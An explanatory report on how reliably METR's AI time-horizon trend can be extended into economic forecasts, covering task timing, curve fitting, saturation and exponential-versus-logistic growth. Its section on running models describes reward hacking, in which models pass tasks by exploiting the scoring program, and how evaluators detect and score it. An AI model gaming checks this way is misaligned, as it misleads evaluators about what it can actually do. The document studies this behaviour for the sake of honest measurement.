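# Extending AI benchmark trends into economic forecasts: how reliable it is

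## What it means to extend a capability trend into an economic forecast

Forecasters who want to know how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect an economy often start by plotting the past results of successive AI models. They extend the rising line to the year in which it reaches some level of human skill, and from that year they estimate how much work AI will take over and how much more the economy will produce. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts this method with reasoning from first principles about how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists for a kind of work, and what it costs to check a model's results. But extrapolation needs little more than a chart, and since 2025 the dominant one has come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It plots the length of the tasks that models can complete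 against the models' release dates.

People already plan by that chart. Investors study it for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in April 2026. A student considering five years of accountancy training also needs to know whether there will be a job at the end of it. Governments must choose what to watch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers revised, recommends that safety measures follow what models can do, since a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it, while labour and education policy can wait for visible effects on the economy. The dates under discussion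 are now very close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, and that many of the premises remain hotly contested. The blogger thezvi, who shares much of the worry, offers a sensible rule in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which is that a plan should not depend on the crucial events coming in 2027 or on their coming later.

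### Benchmarks, time horizons and the logarithmic axis

The forecast starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark might hold 200 programming problems, each with an automatic check; a model that solves 130 scores 65%. Models soon solve nearly all the tasks, and someone writes a harder benchmark. Scores on the two can't be compared, so, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes, there is nothing to draw a long-term trend line on.

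*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) puts models on a common scale, the time people need to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR timed experts on a wide range of software tasks, gave the same tasks to the models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) about 50 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that it is how long a model can work alone. AI agents (models that use tools and act in many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

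Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon at each date had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary axis. Ten doublings turn 1 minute into 1,024, so all but the last few points lie almost flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 minute to 2 minutes is the same as from 8 hours to 16. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line.

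On METR's chart, as reported by Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) has a time horizon of 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. The horizon doubled a little over twice in the first eight months and twice more in the next six, so on a logarithmic axis the points lie close to a straight line with a slight upward bend. Extending the latest pace gives 48 hours after six more months and 192 hours, more than a working month, after a year.

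### Five steps from a score to an output figure

Between that ruler and a claim about the economy lie five steps.

1. A measurement: someone gives AI models a set of tasks and records a score or a time horizon.
2. A fitted trend: the forecaster draws a line through the results of successive models and extends it.
3. A date of full coverage: the forecaster decides at what level AI could do every task in some defined set, at the quality required, and reads off when the line gets there.
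4. The share of real work covered: the forecaster estimates how much paid work consists of tasks like those in the set.
5. The change in output: the forecaster turns that share into a rise in productivity or national income.

Some papers extend a capability trend but stop short of an economic forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's time horizons to a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). It presents the resulting dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, and makes no claim about when AI will replace existing products. Other papers, such as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), give a figure for aggregate productivity.

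In an invented example, a forecaster sees that the best model's 50% horizon on a coding benchmark was 15 minutes two years ago, one hour a year ago, and four hours today. She concludes that the horizon doubles every six months. She assumes that AI will be able to do any office task once the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, which is 5.4 doublings, or about two years and eight months, away. Office work makes up 40% of the country's wages and she expects AI to halve its cost, so she predicts a 20% rise in output (0.4 × 0.5).

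The four-hour horizon in her first step depends on whose times were used to measure the tasks. METR uses skilled contractors who come to each task with little background, and it acknowledges that people who do such work daily would probably be faster. If the office's own staff need half as long, the model's horizon for their work is two hours, and her forecast date moves six months later. Her forecast also assumes that each doubling of the horizon is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the invented record, going from 15 minutes to 30 would have required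 very little improvement, but the forecaster counted it as evidence of fast progress.

The forecast also depends on how fast the time horizon is assumed to grow, and small differences in that rate matter a great deal. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in under two years; if it doubles every eight months, it takes about three and a half. The assumed rate can be too high or too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, METR's estimate for the newest model was around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative.

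A model's time horizon doesn't show that it can do every task of that length. A 50% horizon of one month is an average success rate, and the model may fail some month-long tasks every time. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the invented office wants 80% success, and the best model's 80% horizon today is one hour, the forecast date moves two doublings later, which is a full year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original METR paper, said that if its results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate *many* software tasks that take people a month. Second Thoughts describes how readers turned this into a claim that AI would be able to replace most workers.

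The fourth step assumes that office work resembles the benchmark. METR never claimed this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the chart, noted that models could not reliably do even a remote assistant's work and that the link between rising capability and real-world impact was unclear. Models have improved greatly since then, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's internal estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though both jobs are part of the same research effort. If only half of the country's office work resembles the benchmark, the share falls to 20% of wages and the gain in output to 10%.

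Even that 10% assumes that the saved hours turn into extra output at once. If a manager has to approve every piece and this takes up half the saved time, the gain is 5%. New technology can also take a long time to raise output. Sarma and colleagues point out that the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, though they doubt that software will take as long, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The last step can also underestimate the gain. The calculation in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* holds the economy's mix of tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever AI adds by speeding up research or creating new kinds of work.

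So the same three measurements support very different forecasts, even when nobody disputes the test results. With a four-month doubling time and every other assumption in place, the invented country's output rises 20% in less than two years. With an eight-month doubling time, task lengths based on the staff's own working times, an 80% success rate and the two deductions above, it rises 5% in about five and a half years.

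### S-curves and log-odds

A trend that is straight on a logarithmic axis may not stay straight. Many things that grow by multiplication, such as bacteria in a dish or the number of households with a telephone, follow an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so its rise must eventually slow, even if models keep improving. Statisticians avoid this problem by using log-odds, which have no upper limit. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.2; at 99%, they are 99 to 1 and 4.6. On this scale, the nine points between 90% and 99% are a bigger step than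 the forty between 50% and 90%.

Suppose now that a model family gains exactly one unit of log-odds every year, without ever slowing down.

| Year | Log-odds | Score on the test | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
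| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

In the first two years the score multiplies by about 2.5 a year, so a forecaster could easily mistake its growth for exponential. The score rises fastest at year 4 and hardly moves by year 8. A newspaper might then report that progress has stalled, even though the models have improved by the same amount every year.

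Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. If he is right, words like "exponential" and "stalled" describe the measure, and only loosely the capability behind it. This is most a problem for people who want to say how fast AI is improving in general. It matters less to a forecaster who asks when models will pass one particular threshold, because she needs only a trend that continues in the unit she has chosen. But she runs into trouble when she treats that threshold as a stand-in for the economy.

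### Three things that people call saturation

People use the word "saturation" for three events, and forecasters who mix them up go wrong in opposite directions.

Benchmark saturation occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation can happen below 100%, since no model can be expected to solve a broken task, and METR (2026) notes that faulty tasks could cap every model's score at 98%. A plateau is a levelling-off of capability itself. Full coverage is the point at which AI can do every task in a defined set at the quality required.

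By the spring of 2026, METR's test suite had so few tasks hard enough for the best models that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The models had not plateaued, though. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities were still rising exponentially. But the models still could not do all of the work. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

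A plateau would occur alone if three successive generations of a model scored 41%, 42% and 42% on a test on which people score 95%, and users noticed no difference between them. The models would have stopped improving even though the test still had plenty of hard questions left and there was still plenty of work they couldn't do.

AI can also cover every task in a small set while the technology is still improving and benchmarks still have room to measure it. For example, a parcel depot may need software to read addresses, sort by postcode and flag damaged labels. Once a model does all of this as well as the depot's staff, AI has covered the set. The same model may fail two thirds of a mathematics test, and its successor only half. But the better model would bring the depot little beyond a lower price, so AI's economic effect there could level off while METR's trend line kept rising.

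## How an AI's time horizon is measured

The hypothetical forecaster started from a time horizon of four hours. METR makes many choices when estimating a figure like this, and those choices can easily change it by a factor of two.

### Timing the people

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task when each repair exposes a new fault.

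About four people typically attempt each task. METR sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the *n* successful times, calculated by multiplying them together and taking the *n*th root. If two engineers finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task length is 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 5. When nobody succeeds, or METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after asking an expert. Fithian and Drew Nguyen report that 29% of the task lengths are such estimates.

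METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, so hard tasks can look shorter than they are. Suppose four engineers try a task, three give up after ten hours, and the fourth finishes in five. METR would record this as a five-hour task, though most people with those skills would need more than ten. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This part of METR's method probably underrates the models.

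### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

METR introduced its current set of tasks for these estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks in about 80 families. Most of the tasks, 157, come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds, and the last 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems. No task takes longer than 30 hours. A program scores every answer as a pass or a failure.

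The previous version had 170 tasks. METR added 73 new ones. It also dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily trick the scoring program. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

When METR updated its task suite, the measured horizons of existing models changed. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without a rigid rule for choosing tasks. Published horizons are therefore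 directly comparable only if they come from the same version of the suite. The additional long tasks also made the estimates more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval had run from under 2 hours to 21 hours, and it narrowed to between about 3 and 12 hours.

METR also moved its tests to new software, which affected the results much less. Three models tested on the new suite each had nearly the same horizon under the old and new software.

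### Running the model and catching cheats

To work on a task, an AI model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. It then makes six independent runs at each task in the main set, though its March 2026 note gives eight as typical. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The AI's speed within those limits does not affect its time horizon.

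A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and reading by hand. Several reviewers then check the suspicious runs and change scores if they think it necessary.

How evaluators score cheating can affect a measured time horizon more than any other choice they make. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

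None of the obvious ways to score a run in which the model cheats is clearly right. If METR counts the run as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts the run as a success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out assumes that the honest runs are typical, and they may not be, because a model may cheat more often on tasks it can't solve.

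### The fitted curve

Every task now has a length, and the model has a success rate on it. A model that passes four of six runs has a success rate of 67%. METR fits this formula to all the pairs:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The model's chance of success on a task is *p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the task's length in human working time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so β(log *h* − log *t*) is the model's log-odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.69β.

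The same formula gives the horizon for any other success level. Setting the log-odds equal to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is ¼, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1 and half of it if the slope is 2.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With those values, the formula gives the following chances of success.

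| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The last two rows lie beyond the longest task in the suite, so they rest on the formula alone.

METR estimates *h* and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each AI model separately, without using its release date. The exponential growth appears only when METR plots the horizons against the release dates.

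METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, allowing repeats at each step, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that is not based on a model of how an AI solves problems, so the method does not explain why an AI fails. The paper's fitted horizons summarise results on one benchmark and depend on the human times used and the kind of task.

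### Why estimates become unstable above 16 hours

A curve can locate the 50% point well only if there are both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 upset this balance by solving some of the hardest problems in the suite. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five that it always failed.

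For a model with a horizon above 16 hours, the only tasks beyond the 50% point are the few between 16 and 30 hours long. The fit then depends heavily on the shape of the curve for short tasks, which are plentiful. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

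Careless failures on easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure at 50%. To reduce such penalties, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the predicted success on easy tasks and makes the curve cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the careless failures, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon shortened, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

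Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above the 16 hours where METR's warning starts, and longer than the longest task in the suite. They show that the model did very well, but their exact values mean little.

### What other reasonable choices would give

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program had applied a regularization penalty to steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR then published a note on how much other choices affect the horizon estimates, focusing mostly on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

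The estimated horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve. METR tried about ten alternatives. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used a different formula or just a smoothed average of the success rates. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also checked how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. METR's figures imply that this version would put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

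The estimate also depends on whether it includes the public tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but anyone can read 34 of the 228, including all five from RE-Bench. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

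METR thinks Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench tasks are genuine, because those tasks reward repeated optimisation, which the model does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. If METR is right, a handful of tasks of one type can add almost five hours to a model's time horizon.

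METR is least certain about the errors in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the long tasks have no measured times to average. The tasks recorded as longest also likely include many whose lengths are too high, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Models that solve these tasks get too much credit.

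To find out how much errors in the task lengths matter, METR first reduced every length above eight hours to eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It then tried a technique called SIMEX. It added artificial errors to the task lengths, recorded how far the horizons rose as the errors grew, and extended that relationship back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns that this result is an extrapolation and that it can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

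| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these changes lower the figure, and the last brings it to the bottom of METR's 95% interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that starts at 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours reaches every later threshold about five months later. That starting point is pessimistic, though, because none of these changes accounts for the people who failed the tasks, and counting them raises the horizon.

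METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling decisions, since a different set could easily double or halve a model's horizon. The confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human completion times.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen found in October 2026 that this assumption fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that never falls, and used the same curve for every AI model. If the assumption held, the spline would be a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

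A fuller version of the method uses item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Each task's difficulty depends partly on its length, partly on its family and partly on features specific to that task. A task that strong models fail gets a high difficulty even if people finish it quickly.

Both versions predicted results on tasks outside the fit better than the shared-slope logistic curve did, on all twelve measures. The spline was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a person needs for a task is a very weak predictor of whether an AI will succeed. The correction therefore matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The affected models are mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, so the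 correction changes the early part of the trend much more than the latest points.

Fithian and Nguyen also found that an AI's repeated runs on the same task are correlated, although METR's basic formula treats them as independent. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they were independent. Six runs on one task therefore give much less information than runs on six different tasks, and extra runs can't make up for a shortage of long tasks.

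Even so, the reanalysis partly supports METR's chart. Item-response theory gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled these scores, the scores almost exactly matched METR's original points. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on software tasks even where they are a poor measure of how long a task the model can do. A forecaster can use either measure to judge whether progress is steady, but predicting when AI will manage a task of a particular length requires the conversion into hours, which is less reliable.

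### Doubling times hold up better than horizons

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler re-examined the errors in human task times and their effect on the growth rate. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. The effect was much larger if the errors were all in the same direction, as they would be if METR's contractors were generally faster or slower than typical professionals. A shared error as large as the usual difference between two people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

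The two results are consistent because a doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long, and the trend line moves up the logarithmic axis without becoming steeper. At a four-month doubling time, the line would reach any particular length almost five months earlier.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope of the trend, but only slightly over a long period. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If the last point is instead the 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks, the average doubling time becomes 5.2 months.

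The same error can badly distort a trend measured over a short period. Lee notes that METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was twice its figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was about 7 hours, most of that increase disappears. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. A trend fitted to the last three or four models mostly reflects this kind of noise.

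ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining possible bias without more data from METR. If the most skilled contractors took the hardest tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short compared with those of the easy tasks. The measured horizons of the newest models, which depend most on the hard tasks, would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the chart suggests.

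### The November 2026 update

By the autumn, METR needed longer tasks. Fithian and Nguyen thought it would be difficult to go beyond 30 hours. They also warned that the new tasks might not keep the nearly linear relationship between length and difficulty, so progress could seem to speed up or slow down simply because the tasks had changed.

Kinniment and colleagues published the update with these longer tasks on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports its main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

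These figures agree well with the earlier ones. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would pass 40 hours in mid-August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. This suggests that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 wasn't wildly exaggerated, but doesn't prove it, because the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

The lengths of the new tasks are also partly estimates. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around April 2027. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, that date would move to December 2026 or August 2027.

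## Whether past data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

The April 2027 date for month-long tasks assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. If the horizon is following a logistic curve instead, it may level off before it reaches a month. Past growth is good evidence about whether a slowdown has started, but much weaker evidence about whether one is coming, because the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential.

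### How long the two curves agree

The exponential 2^*n* and the logistic curve 1000/(1 + 999 · 2^(−*n*)), where *n* counts periods of equal length, both start at 1 and roughly double in each of the first few periods, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| *n* | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.03 |
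| 8 | 256 | 204 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.10 |

The ratio in the last column equals (2^*n* + 999)/1000. It reaches 2 just before *n* = 10, at the logistic curve's inflection point, halfway to its ceiling. The choice of tasks alone could double or halve a measured horizon, so a forecaster can't tell from a single measurement which curve she is on until the inflection point.

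Several readings together distinguish an exponential from an S-curve better than one does. Errors shared by every model don't affect the growth between them, so a forecaster can look at how much the horizon grows in each period. The exponential always grows by 100%. The logistic curve grows by 66% between *n* = 8 and *n* = 9, by 49% in the next period and by 33% in the one after. The warning sign of an S-curve is a doubling time that gets longer from one group of models to the next.

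A straight line's fit to the chart is nearly useless for telling an exponential from an S-curve. Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of 0.98 for their line, meaning that the release date accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a straight line through the logarithms of the logistic values from *n* = 0 to *n* = 10 has an R² of 0.996, even though that curve has lost half its growth rate by *n* = 10. Almost any series that rises steadily for years will have a high R².

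Early growth also doesn't show where the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 1,023 at *n* = 10, one less than the exponential. The curve would then bend ten doublings later, which is more than three years if each doubling takes four months.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. The next table shows how long a 16-hour horizon that at first doubles about every four months would take to reach a working month and a working year. The first row is a super-exponential curve, in which the growth rate itself rises, as it might if AI helped to build better AI.

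| Shape of growth | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 12 | 21 |
| Exponential | 13.5 | 28 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 14.5 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | 23.5 | never |

For month-long tasks, the first three shapes give forecasts that differ by less than three months, far less than the uncertainty about the starting point. For year-long tasks, the forecast depends mostly on which shape is assumed. The super-exponential curve also has a problem at long range, because it exceeds every finite task length within 40 months.

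### How the choice of years moves the date

A forecaster who assumes exponential growth must still choose which models to fit. Kwa and colleagues, using models from 2019 to early 2025, found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days. In January 2026, METR published three more estimates, each with a different starting year. Growing from a time horizon of 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, and growing to a working year takes 7.0.

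| Models in the fit | Days per doubling | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 | 23 | 47 |
| Since 2019 (METR, January 2026) | 196 | 22 | 45 |
| Since 2023 (METR, January 2026) | 131 | 15 | 30 |
| Since 2024 (METR, January 2026) | 89 | 10 | 20 |

So the choice of starting year more than doubles the wait. Some of the difference could be noise. On METR's older set of tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the 162 to 223 days since 2019. On the newer tasks it was 107 to 161 days, just below the long-run range. The doubling time since 2024, which was 109 days on the older tasks, is the least certain because the whole January trend contains only 11 record-setting models.

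Choosing a window also means interpreting what happened in 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecaster who starts the fit in 2024 assumes that whatever changed then will last, while one who starts in 2019 treats the recent pace as a fast stretch that will average out.

The choice of doubling time can matter more than anything else in a long forecast. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a doubling time of about seven months to 2030 and get AI roughly 200 times as capable as GPT-5. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, the same period contains more than 12 doublings, which gives a multiple of more than 5,000. Both multiples describe growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete. O'Neill and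 colleagues use their multiple as a measure of capability in a paper about the whole economy, though they add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

Evidence that progress is now speeding up depends on the same kind of choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks its researchers spent at the company, compares Anthropic's recent progress on an index of benchmark results with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7.

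Other readers of the same chart estimated different slopes. dprkay (2026) redrew it with different subsets of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, though he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An acceleration looks likely, but its size is too uncertain to support a forecast of a specific date.

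### A logistic curve fitted to METR's chart

Kwa and colleagues had considered a logistic curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint of February 2026, fitted one themselves and put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and this formula:

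*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* and σ mean the same as in METR's formula, and *d* is the model's release date. γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, and δ₂ sets its position in time.

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies:

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

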